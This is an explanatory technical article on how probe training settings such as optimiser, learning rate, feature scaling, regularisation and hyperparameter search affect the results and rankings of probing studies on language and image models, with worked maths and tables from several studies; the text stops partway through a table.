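# How probe training choices change the conclusions of probing studies

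## What a probing study measures and which choices it contains

Probing is a method for finding out what the internal activations of a trained neural network contain. When a network processes an input, each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called the representation of the input at that layer. In a language model, this list usually has a few thousand entries, and a person can rarely tell what any one of them means. To test whether the representation carries some property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, records their representations, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the representations. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the researcher takes this as evidence that the representation contains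 the property in a form that a classifier of that kind can use.

Probing is about a decade old. In the 2022 survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Work on translation systems and sentence embeddings followed, and Alain and Bengio proposed the same method for vision models in 2016. Early researchers took a high score to show the "quality" or "extractability" of the information, and a low score to mean that the property was missing. But Belinkov points out that a probe's score cannot show whether the network uses the property, and that the score depends on the probe as well as the network. Besides the type of classifier, it depends on the optimiser, the learning rate, the penalty, the number of examples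 and many other choices.

### One study from start to finish

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether language models represent grammaticality separately from a sentence's probability. They used 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books as the grammatical class. To make the ungrammatical class, they damaged copies of these sentences by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Labels made this way are easy to produce but noisy. When another language model classified 5,000 sentences of each kind, it labelled about 6% of the originals ungrammatical and about 6% of the damaged copies grammatical.

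They ran the sentences through six open models of roughly one to nine billion parameters and kept, at every layer, the vector at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one; here it was mostly the closing punctuation mark). In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each such vector has 4,096 entries. On these vectors they fitted a logistic regression, the commonest kind of probe. For a representation $h$ it computes a weighted sum of the entries, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability:

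$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per entry and defines a direction in the space of activations; the further a representation lies along it, the higher its score. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

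Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ (1 or 0) and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to label 1. If the label is 1, the example adds about 0.11 to the sum when the probe gives that label a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 when it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. DS100's textbook chapter *A Loss Function for the Logistic Model* notes that this quantity is also called log loss, logistic loss and negative log likelihood. Wang and colleagues added an L2 regularisation penalty, $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$, which grows with the size of the weights and so keeps the probe from fitting accidental patterns in its training examples.

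Minimising the training loss cannot determine $\alpha$, because that loss is always lowest with no penalty. Researchers therefore usually divide the data into three parts. The training set is used to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between probes with different settings, and the test set to compute the score reported in the paper. The test set should not be used before that final step. Wang and colleagues used 80% of their synthetic sentences for training and 20% for validation. At every layer they tried eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 32, and they kept the layer and penalty with the highest validation AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted 256 probes and tested one.

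Their test sets were harder than most because the sentences came from a different source than the training data. They used three existing benchmarks of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. On one of them, CoLA, the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.82 (95% interval). The baseline, which was the average log-probability the model assigns to the words in a sentence, had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.70. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probe's interval did not overlap the baseline's in 17 of 18 cases.

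### What a probe setting can change

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether this is high or low, which can't be answered without a baseline. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats much of probing as comparison. It defines a probing configuration as a task, an encoder (the model and layer that supply the representation) and a probe. It notes that the two sides of a comparison usually differ in only one of these, so that nothing else can explain a difference in their results.

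Most conclusions from probing studies rest on one of three comparisons. Researchers compare probe performance between two models on the same property, between two layers of one model to say where the property emerges, or between the real property and a baseline. The baseline may be always guessing the most common label, a copy of the network with random weights, or a control task, whose random labels a probe can learn only by memorising. The random network is harder to beat than it may seem, because probes can decode a fair amount even from random weights.

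A probe setting is any choice in training the probe that leaves the probed model unchanged. Sometimes such a choice changes only the scores. Belinkov mentions, "somewhat anecdotally", studies in which more complex probes scored higher but ranked the representations in the same order. The ranking can also change. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, trained linear probes on 169 image encoders with different amounts of labelled data. With all the ImageNet training images, an encoder called SwAV beat one called MSN by 76% to 74%. With three images per class, the same two encoders ranked the other way, and MSN won by 63% to 37%. A study that used only one of these amounts of data could not have detected this ranking reversal.

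A setting can also change the direction $w$ even when the probe's scores stay similar, which matters when somebody uses the direction for something other than scoring. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with the difference-in-means probe, whose direction is the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. The two were close at recognising high-stakes conversations in unfamiliar data, with AUROCs of 0.774 and 0.737. They then steered the model by adding each kind of direction to the activations of low-stakes conversations, and asked it whether the stakes were high. When the added vector was twice as long as the distance between the class averages, the difference-in-means direction moved the model's answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between the classes, and the logistic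 regression direction moved it by 0.32 times. This result may not generalise, because the study covers one model, the text that the model generated hardly changed under either direction, and a variant of logistic regression steered best for sycophancy.

### An accounting of the observed score

To see how a setting does any of this, it helps to take the score apart. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, do so for learned predictors in general. Let $E(f)$ be the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on new data. Write $f^*$ for the best predictor of any kind, $f^*_F$ for the best within the chosen family (all linear probes, for instance), $f_n$ for the member of the family that fits the $n$ training examples best, and $\tilde f_n$ for what the optimiser returns when it stops. Then, on average over training sets,

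$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so this is true by construction. Learning theory still runs on much the same split, as the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) shows. For a probing study it is handier to count in scores than in losses, and to add what happens after training:

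**observed score = best score that a probe of the chosen type could reach − estimation gap − optimisation gap ± test noise ± selection effects**

Claims about a representation are claims about the first term on the right, which is how well a linear probe could separate the classes with unlimited examples and perfect training. The terms after it come from the experiment.

The estimation gap is the score lost because the probe was trained on finitely many examples. Bottou and Bousquet's simplest bound on the corresponding error for linear predictors is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of training examples. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many examples, and longer representations need more examples for the same bound. They note that the bound is pessimistic. The optimisation gap is the score lost because training stopped short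 of the best fit to its objective. Test noise comes from the finite test set and can raise or lower the score.

Selection effects arise when a researcher tries several versions and reports one. Choosing among 256 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B did not inflate the test score, because the choice used other data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes a comparison of probe designs by their best score across 100 random seeds, which will be higher than a typical run's score. Selection can also favour one of the methods being compared. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer using the difference-in-means probe and then scored logistic regression at the same layer, and they acknowledge a mild bias toward difference-in-means.

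The terms partly depend on one another. A stronger penalty usually narrows the estimation gap but lowers the best score the probe can reach. The optimisation gap can be negative, because stopping training early may produce a probe that fits new examples better than the one that best fits the training examples. The size of each term also can't be determined from a single score. A score of 0.78 could come from a badly trained probe on a rich representation or a well trained probe on a poor one. Extra runs can partly separate the terms. Dubois and colleagues trained and scored probes on different portions of the data, and found that limited labelled examples are now the largest source of error for modern image encoders, ahead of the encoders' failure to make classes linearly separable.

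### Equal and unequal costs

Suppose that representation A could support a score of 90 and B one of 86. A setting that costs both of them 5 points gives 85 and 81, and the comparison comes out as it should. A setting that costs A 8 points and B 2 gives 82 and 84, and the conclusion flips. With $S$ for the best reachable score and $G$ for the two gaps together,

$$\text{observed difference} = (S_A - S_B) - (G_A - G_B) + \text{noise and selection}$$

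Only the difference between the gaps does any damage to a comparison. (An equal cost can still mislead anyone who takes a low score as proof that a property is absent.)

Many papers try to avoid this by training every probe in the same way. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), which studies language models that read hospital records, argues that differences between its results reflect the representations because the optimisation settings were identical across models, layers and inputs. This does not follow, because representations can respond differently to the same settings. For example, a learning rate that suits activations with large entries may be far too slow for activations with small ones. The study did try half and double its learning rate with three seeds, but only on one layer of one model, so it did not test whether a rival representation's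 score would change in the same way.

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) is a reproduction study. It re-examines a claim that brief extra training on unlabelled data makes two models of EEG recordings (electrical activity of the brain) much better at detecting seizures. The headline gains of 36.2 and 29.5 AUROC points vanished on the original data split once the pretrained weights were loaded properly and the probe was attached to the encoder's output with dropout, a source of deliberate randomness, switched off. Those were mostly code fixes, but the smaller gains on other splits depended on how the probes were trained. With one fixed training recipe for all probes, the extra training still seemed to help the model BIOT by 1.9 to 9.2 points. These gains shrank when every probe got the same generous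 search over learning rates and penalties, so the fixed recipe had apparently hurt the unadapted representation more. Of 18 comparisons with tuned probes, 12 were equivalent to no effect within 3 points, and 6 remained unresolved.

### The settings

Settings that researchers don't choose themselves still take default values. By default, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard Python tool, applies an L2 penalty and stops after at most 100 iterations. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which follows probes through a model's pretraining, uses no penalty and always trains for 50 epochs (passes over the data). The table lists the choices with values from the studies above.

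| Setting | What it decides | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The algorithm that searches for the weights | L-BFGS (scikit-learn default); Adam (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*); AdamW (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) |
| Learning rate | The size of each step, for Adam and its relatives | 0.0001 (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*); 0.0004 (Johny and Sankoorikal, fixed recipe); 0.01 (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*) |
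| Training length | When the search stops | 10 epochs, or up to 500 with early stopping (Johny and Sankoorikal); 1,000 steps (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) |
| Batch size | Examples per step | 16 (*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*); 256 (Johny and Sankoorikal); the whole training set (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) |
| Feature scaling | Whether every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 | Standardised (Wang and colleagues); both raw and standardised (Johny and Sankoorikal, tuned probes) |
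| Regularisation | The penalty on the weights | C = 1 (scikit-learn default); λ = 10 (Bajwa and Poesio); weight decay 0.003 (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) |
| Hyperparameter search | How many versions compete on the validation set | 8 per layer (Wang and colleagues); 30 (Johny and Sankoorikal) |
| Number of examples | How much labelled data the study has | 3 per class for training (Dubois and colleagues); whole datasets from hundreds to over 100,000 (Zhu and colleagues) |
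| Type of probe | The family of functions | Logistic regression; difference in means (Bajwa and Poesio); a network with 20 hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Token pooling | Which positions in the text count | Last token (Wang and colleagues); mean (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*); learned attention (Bajwa and Poesio) |
| Random seed | Chance elements such as starting weights | 5 seeds (Johny and Sankoorikal); 100 (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) |
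| Data split | Which examples train the probe and which test it | 80/20 (Bajwa and Poesio); five rotations of held-out patients (Johny and Sankoorikal) |
| Layer | Where the probe reads | Best on validation data (Wang and colleagues); halfway through the model (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) |

The learning rates span a factor of 100. The regularisation values are harder to compare because scikit-learn's C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, while a larger λ or α means a stronger penalty.

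## Optimiser, learning rate and feature scale

The studies described so far use learning rates that differ by a factor of 100, but neither the learning rate nor the optimiser should affect the result for the most common kind of probe, logistic regression. Its cross-entropy loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards in any direction of weight space, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Adding an L2 penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction. If both classes occur in the training data, the loss then has exactly one minimum, and every solver that reaches it returns the same weights and score.

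Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, compared their own logistic regression probe, written to run on graphics processors, with scikit-learn's. The predicted probabilities agreed to within 0.001 for values of C between 0.01 and 100.

The argument fails if training stops before the solver reaches the lowest point of the loss, which is most likely when the features have very different scales. It also fails if the loss has no lowest point, which happens when a probe trained without a penalty can classify every training example correctly.

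### Four optimisers

All the usual optimisers start from the gradient of the loss, which for logistic regression is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)\,h_i$$

Each example's contribution to the gradient $g$ lies along its representation $h_i$ and grows with the probe's error on that example. The optimisers differ in how they use $g$ to update the weights.

**SGD** (stochastic gradient descent) computes the gradient $g$ on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short way against it: $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so with a constant learning rate the weights keep fluctuating around the minimum, and they fluctuate more when $\eta$ is larger. Researchers usually shrink the learning rate towards zero during training to reduce this fluctuation.

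**Adam** keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each weight then moves by roughly $\eta$ per step whether its gradient is large or small, so differences in feature scale affect training much less. AdamW, the variant used in the Gemini study, also shrinks the weights a little at each step, separately from the gradient update. This differs from adding an L2 penalty to the loss, and AdamW does not generally end at the minimum of the penalised loss.

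**LARS** (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling) is meant for training with very large batches. It multiplies each layer's step by the length of that layer's weight vector divided by the length of its gradient. A linear probe has only one layer, so LARS changes how far the probe moves at each step but doesn't correct for differences in scale between features.

**L-BFGS** uses all the training examples at every step. It estimates the curvature of the loss from how the gradient changed over the last few steps, and uses this to estimate roughly where the minimum lies. It then tries different step lengths in that direction, so the researcher has no learning rate to tune. Using the full training set at every step would be far too slow for a large network, but it suits probes because the researcher can compute the frozen model's activations once and keep them in memory.

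### Two features on different scales

Near its minimum, any smooth loss looks like a quadratic bowl. Take a probe with two weights, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their distances from their best values, and suppose that the loss is 100 times more sharply curved along the second weight than along the first:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1\cdot e_1^2 + 100\cdot e_2^2\right)$$

The gradient along each weight is its curvature times its error. A step of plain gradient descent therefore multiplies each error by a fixed factor:

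$$e_1 \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,e_1, \qquad e_2 \leftarrow (1-100\,\eta)\,e_2$$

The second error shrinks only if $1-100\eta$ lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate must be below 0.02. The first weight could use a learning rate 100 times as large, but both weights share one.

| Learning rate | Steep direction: error left after 100 steps | Flat direction: error left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
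| 0.001 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 0.01 | none (gone after one step) | 37% |
| 0.019 | 0.003% | 15% |
| 0.021 | about 14,000 times the original error | 12% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the error in the steep direction disappears immediately, but removing 99% of the error in the flat direction takes about 460 steps. No stable learning rate does much better.

In logistic regression, the curvature along weight $j$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)\,h_{ij}^2$ over the training examples, so a feature whose entries are 10 times as large produces 100 times the curvature. If one encoder's activations are all 10 times as large as another's, its probe needs a learning rate 100 times smaller to make the same progress.

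Standardising removes the problem in the example. After the researcher subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both curvatures are equal, and one learning rate suits both weights. (With an L2 penalty, rescaling also changes how strongly the penalty acts on each feature, so it moves the minimum as well as speeding up the approach to it.)

However, standardising does not help with correlated features. Two standardised features with a correlation of 0.98 have a relative curvature of 1.98 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.02 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls. The ratio is 99, so training is about as slow as before. Adam doesn't help either, because it adjusts each weight separately. L-BFGS works better because it estimates curvature along combinations of weights.

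### Stopping before the minimum

Researchers stop training a probe after a fixed number of steps or epochs, when the loss or its gradient is small enough, or when the validation score stops improving. Only the second rule checks for convergence. Even with that rule, the optimiser may reach its iteration limit first, and scikit-learn then prints a warning and returns a probe that has not converged.

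If a study varies the amount of data but fixes the number of epochs, probes given more examples also train for more steps. With batches of 256, fifty epochs take 200 steps for 1,000 examples and about 19,500 steps for 100,000. A probe that improves with more examples may then be improving partly because it trained for longer.

Stopping a probe's training early acts much like an L2 penalty, as the two-feature example shows. If both weights start at zero, then after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the weight in the steep direction has reached its final value and the weight in the flat direction has reached 63% of its final value. A fully converged probe with an L2 penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ and $\lambda = 0.58$ would have almost the same weights, with the steep one at 99% of its unpenalised value and the flat one at 63%. Like any penalty, early stopping may raise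 the score on new examples if the flat directions contain mostly noise.

A probe learns to use large-variance directions first, so a short training run lowers its score if the property lies in small-variance directions. Short runs therefore favour representations that hold the property in large-variance directions, even if a converged probe could read it equally well from other representations.

The first step of gradient descent has an especially simple form. With all weights at zero, the probe gives every example a probability of 0.5, and if the classes are balanced the gradient reduces to

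$$-g = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}\right)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations of the two classes. After one step, then, a logistic regression probe is a difference-in-means probe, and only later steps turn its direction away from that. Adam starts differently. Its first step moves every weight by the same amount and keeps only the sign of each entry of $\mu_+ - \mu_-$.

### Separable data without a penalty

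If some direction separates the two classes perfectly in the training set, increasing the weights along it always makes every correct prediction more confident and so lowers the loss. Without a penalty on the weights, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, and the weights grow indefinitely.

This case is common in probing because representations have many dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one, if the examples are in general position. Many probing datasets are smaller than that.

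For accuracy or AUROC, the growing length of $w$ is harmless, since both depend only on the direction of $w$ (and accuracy on the threshold). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the direction goes. Under gradient descent with a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

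where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, which a hard-margin support vector machine also finds:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every example } n$$

Here $x_n$ is the representation, with its sign flipped for negative examples, so $w\cdot x_n > 0$ means a correct answer. Of all the boundaries that separate the classes, this one is furthest from the nearest examples. The loss includes neither the margin nor the length of the weights.

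This happens because the loss makes each example's influence on the weights close to $e^{-w\cdot x_n}$ once the weights are large. If the examples nearest the boundary have $w\cdot x_n = 10$ and some others have 20, the nearest ones have about 22,000 times as much influence. Late in training, only the nearest examples still affect the direction, and the weights end up as a combination of them. In a dataset with noisy labels, these examples are likely to include mislabelled ones.

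The drift is very slow. For almost every dataset, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, while the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$. Going from 1,000 steps to a million therefore cuts the loss to about a thousandth but only halves the distance. A solver that stops when the loss is small stops long before the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues add that the direction can keep improving while the validation loss rises. The growing weights make the probe more confident about the validation examples it gets wrong, which can raise the loss more than a better boundary lowers it. Stopping at the lowest validation loss may therefore give a less accurate probe than stopping at the highest validation accuracy.

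Changing the constant learning rate does not fix this slow convergence either. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that $1/\log t$ is the best rate a fixed step can achieve across a broad family of losses. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the direction still converges to the maximum margin at the same rate when steps are so large that the loss does not fall steadily.

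A different optimiser may lead to a different direction. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different bias. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours the largest margin under a different measure of length (the sum of the absolute weights). So on separable data, two unpenalised probes can reach a training loss near zero, classify every training example correctly, and still point in different directions however long they are trained. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, points out that some of these directions generalise better than others, and uses the large margin to explain why the one gradient descent finds tends to do well. The theorems do not quantify the effect on test score, which depends on the dataset.

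*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* trains its probes for 50 epochs without a penalty. If the training data are separable, each probe is a point on a path towards the maximum-margin direction, and training for 500 epochs would have given a somewhat different probe. Even a very small L2 penalty gives the loss a single minimum, whose direction also approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. A converged probe with a weak penalty is therefore close to the direction that unpenalised gradient descent would take a very long time to reach.

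### Seven vision models and three recipes

The most direct evidence that these choices can reverse the kind of comparison that papers publish comes from image models. In *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used seven pretrained encoders from their original developers. Six (DINO, MoCo v3, Mugs, iBOT, MSN and MAE) were trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, while the seventh, DeiT, was trained with the labels. Researchers commonly rank pretraining methods by training linear probes on such encoders, but each method's developers have their own recipe for training the probes.

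Lee and colleagues trained probes on every encoder with three of these recipes. The DINO recipe uses SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 1,024 images, and gives the probe the concatenated outputs of the last four layers. The MoCo v3 recipe also uses SGD, but with a learning rate of 3, batches of 4,096 and only the last layer. The MAE recipe uses LARS with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 16,384. It also puts batch normalisation in front of the probe, which during training standardises each feature using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. All three recipes run for 90 or 100 epochs without a penalty.

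They then added batch normalisation without trainable parameters to the first two recipes and changed nothing else. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each probe classified correctly.

| Encoder | DINO recipe | MoCo v3 recipe | MAE recipe | DINO recipe, normalised | MoCo v3 recipe, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (supervised) | 79.43 | 78.85 | 79.23 | 79.33 | 78.83 |
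| Mugs | 77.94 | 72.42 | 77.67 | 77.53 | 76.03 |
| iBOT | 77.83 | 71.48 | 76.87 | 77.18 | 75.90 |
| MSN | 76.63 | 73.68 | 76.31 | 76.76 | 75.56 |
| DINO | 76.86 | 70.53 | 75.91 | 76.27 | 75.26 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.84 | 73.20 | 72.91 | 73.10 | 72.10 |
| MAE | 32.30 | 59.09 | 67.27 | 67.40 | 67.35 |

DINO beats MoCo v3 by 29 points under DINO's probe recipe but loses by 2.7 points under MoCo v3's. A researcher who used either recipe for both encoders could have truthfully claimed to compare them under identical settings. DeiT's score varies by 0.6 points, while MAE's more than doubles between the first recipe and the third.

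With normalised features, DINO leads MoCo v3 by 3.2 points under both DINO's and MoCo v3's recipes, and by 3.0 under MAE's. Most encoders' three normalised scores lie within about a point of each other, and the widest range is 1.6 points, for Mugs. The seven encoders rank in the same order under each normalised recipe. They also rank in that order with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image from the 20 most similar training images and needs no optimiser.

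The recipes differ in more than their optimisers. DINO's recipe gives the probe features from four layers instead of one, and the extra information may explain part of the difference between the columns. It cannot explain the effect of normalisation, because normalisation was the only change between the first and fourth columns. That change raised MoCo v3 by 25 points and MAE by 35, and lowered DINO by 0.6.

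The cause of the instability is less clear. Lee and colleagues attribute it to differences in how widely the activations spread, and observe that MAE and MoCo v3 have the widest distributions. But at a low learning rate, a probe should learn faster from larger features, and these two encoders did worst under the recipe with the lowest rate. Very uneven variance across directions would fit the results better, because the probe would then have had too little time to learn from the low-variance directions. The study does not report how the variance is distributed, so this is a guess.

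It is also hard to tell from an encoder's pretraining method whether its probe scores will be stable. The official DINO encoder's scores varied by 6.3 points across the three original recipes, but those of a DINO encoder that Lee and colleagues trained for 100 epochs varied by only 1.5. They also trained reduced versions of Mugs, which combines three learning objectives. The full version scored between 74.4 and 75.0 with every recipe, while the version with only the "local group" objective scored 31.3, 59.5 and 66.4.

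### A larger benchmark of image encoders

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) repeated the normalisation test on a larger scale in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, with 26 pretrained encoders and one standard training recipe for each kind of evaluation. Normalising the features greatly improved the probes on some encoders, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, but made no difference to others, such as DINO. The encoders that gained most had generally learned by filling in hidden parts of images, as MAE does.

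The result for DINO is consistent with the earlier study, where normalisation made almost no difference under DINO's own recipe, although it raised DINO's score by 4.7 points under the MoCo v3 recipe. How much a representation gains from normalisation depends on the recipe's learning rate, so a benchmark with one recipe cannot separate the effects of the two.

With normalised features, linear probes and nearest-neighbour classifiers gave almost the same ranking of the 26 encoders on ImageNet (rank correlation 0.99). Because the two classifiers work so differently, their agreement suggests that the ranking reflects the representations rather than how the probes were trained.

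Marks and colleagues also ran a fine-tuning experiment that bears on early stopping, although fine-tuning changes the encoder too. They trained MaskFeat on datasets of different sizes, with and without batch normalisation before the last layer. Normalisation helped a lot when the dataset was small and training took few steps, but only a little when training took many steps, as we would expect if bad scaling mainly slows training.

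### Tuning Adam against running L-BFGS

If a learning rate suits one representation but not another, a researcher can search for a good rate for each. Lehmann and colleagues measured the resources this search takes and how much accuracy a better solver could still add. Their software compares encoders for satellite and aerial images. For this test, they trained probes on five datasets for two very different encoders: ResNet-18, a small general-purpose network, and DINOv3-SAT ViT-L/16, a large network pretrained on satellite images.

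Both solvers minimised the same penalised loss, starting from zero weights, at each of eight values of C from 0.0001 to 1,000. L-BFGS needed no other tuning. For Adam, the researchers also tried 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 3 at each value of C, with batches of 1,024. Each Adam run stopped after 2,000 epochs, or earlier if an epoch failed to improve the best training loss by more than a millionth. For each solver, encoder and dataset, they kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

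| | L-BFGS | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Probes trained | 80 | 960 |
| Total fitting time on one GPU | 1.4 minutes | 72.5 minutes |
| Mean test accuracy | 80.0 | 79.7 |

L-BFGS matched or beat Adam in 8 of the 10 combinations of encoder and dataset. The average difference was only 0.3 points, as expected for two solvers with the same minimum. Some of it may come from Adam's constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around the minimum, and some from chance in the validation scores, since the best Adam probe came from 96 candidates and the best L-BFGS probe from 8. The search with L-BFGS was 52 times faster overall, mostly because it didn't have to try 12 learning rates. A single fit was only about 4.4 times faster.

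The 0.3-point gap offers little reassurance about studies that train every probe with Adam at one fixed learning rate, because getting Adam that close took a separate search for every encoder and dataset. In Johny and Sankoorikal's EEG study, a similar search helped some representations more than others.

Lehmann and colleagues never standardised features, so their results don't test the remedy that Lee and colleagues recommend. They did vary what they call input normalisation, which rescales the pixels before they enter the encoder, using the mean and standard deviation of either the new dataset or the encoder's pretraining images. Using the pretraining statistics rather than the new dataset's raised scores by 1.8 points on average across 1,120 pairs of encoder and dataset, with individual changes from −14.7 to +37.5 points. SatlasNet, a 152-layer encoder, went from 59.4 to 80.4 on a dataset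 of aerial scenes. The five best encoders in the comparison were only 1.2 points apart.

Pixel scaling changes the representation that the encoder produces, so it is not strictly a probe setting. Bad pixel scaling and bad feature scaling both lead to low probe scores, which makes them easy to confuse in a results table, but better probe training can fix only bad feature scaling.

### Very large values in language models

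These experiments all used image encoders, but the same arithmetic of curvature applies to any activations. Language model activations often have a few entries whose values are far larger than the rest. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 50, all the others have a standard deviation of 1, and none are correlated. The curvatures then differ by a factor of 2,500. If gradient descent uses the learning rate that fits the large entry's weight in a single step, the other weights still have 67% of their error after 1,000 steps. The large entry therefore slows training even if it is unrelated to the property being probed. Adam and L-BFGS are much less affected by this particular pattern, and so is a probe on standardised features, such as the one Wang and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B.

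Standardising needs care when large values are rare, because a handful of them can determine the standard deviation. Lehmann and colleagues found an example in one of their radar datasets, which marks missing pixels with the value −9,999. The marker occurs in only four images, but including it raises the standard deviation of one channel from 3.6 to 105 decibels, which makes the ordinary values about 29 times smaller after standardisation. Something similar can happen in a language model if an entry is huge only at certain tokens, such as the first one in the text. Standardising with statistics from all tokens would then shrink the entry's normal variation at the tokens where the probe reads it. A researcher can avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation only at those tokens, and only on the training set.

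Entries that hardly vary cause the opposite problem. Dividing them by their tiny standard deviations puts them on the same scale as every other feature, so if their variation is noise, the probe has more noise to fit.

Standardising also changes what the weights mean. If a probe trained on standardised features has weight $w_j$ for entry $j$, the equivalent weight for the raw activation is $w_j/s_j$, where $s_j$ is the entry's standard deviation. The converted probe makes the same predictions if the constant $b$ is adjusted to match. But the two weight vectors can point in very different directions, so the probe's direction has to be in the same units as the activations it is added to, or the difference-in-means direction it is compared with.

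## Regularisation and hyperparameter search

An L2 penalty gives logistic regression exactly one best set of weights, but the researcher has to choose the penalty's strength. Many papers report one value, such as C = 1, and use it for every layer and model. The same value can result in very different penalties depending on the number of training examples, the size of the activations and the software used to fit the probe.

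### Sample size and the meaning of C

The L2-penalised objective for a probe is

$$J(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w,b) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on example $i$, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty relative to the average loss. The constant $b$ usually carries no penalty.

C works differently. As scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* explains, C multiplies the sum of the losses, which grows with every added example, while the penalty stays the same size. Dividing that objective by $Cn$ turns it into the one above, with

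$$\lambda = \frac{1}{Cn}$$

With C = 1, a probe trained on 200 examples has a $\lambda$ of 0.005, and one trained on 20,000 examples has a $\lambda$ of 0.00005. The first penalty is a hundred times as strong, although the reported C would be the same for both probes.

A fixed C is still a reasonable choice. It is equivalent to a normal prior on the weights with mean zero and variance C, and a prior should matter less as the data grow. For L2 penalties, the scikit-learn documentation also cites theory in favour of keeping C constant as examples are added. But changing the number of examples at a fixed C also changes $\lambda$, and copying C from a study with far more data gives a much stronger penalty than that study used.

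According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the notes for a release still in development, a parameter called alpha will replace C, with alpha = 1/C. The default models will stay the same. However, the library's SGDClassifier, which can fit the same logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent, already has an alpha parameter, and scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* defines it without the division by $n$.

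| Parameter | λ | Value that gives λ = 0.0001 with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
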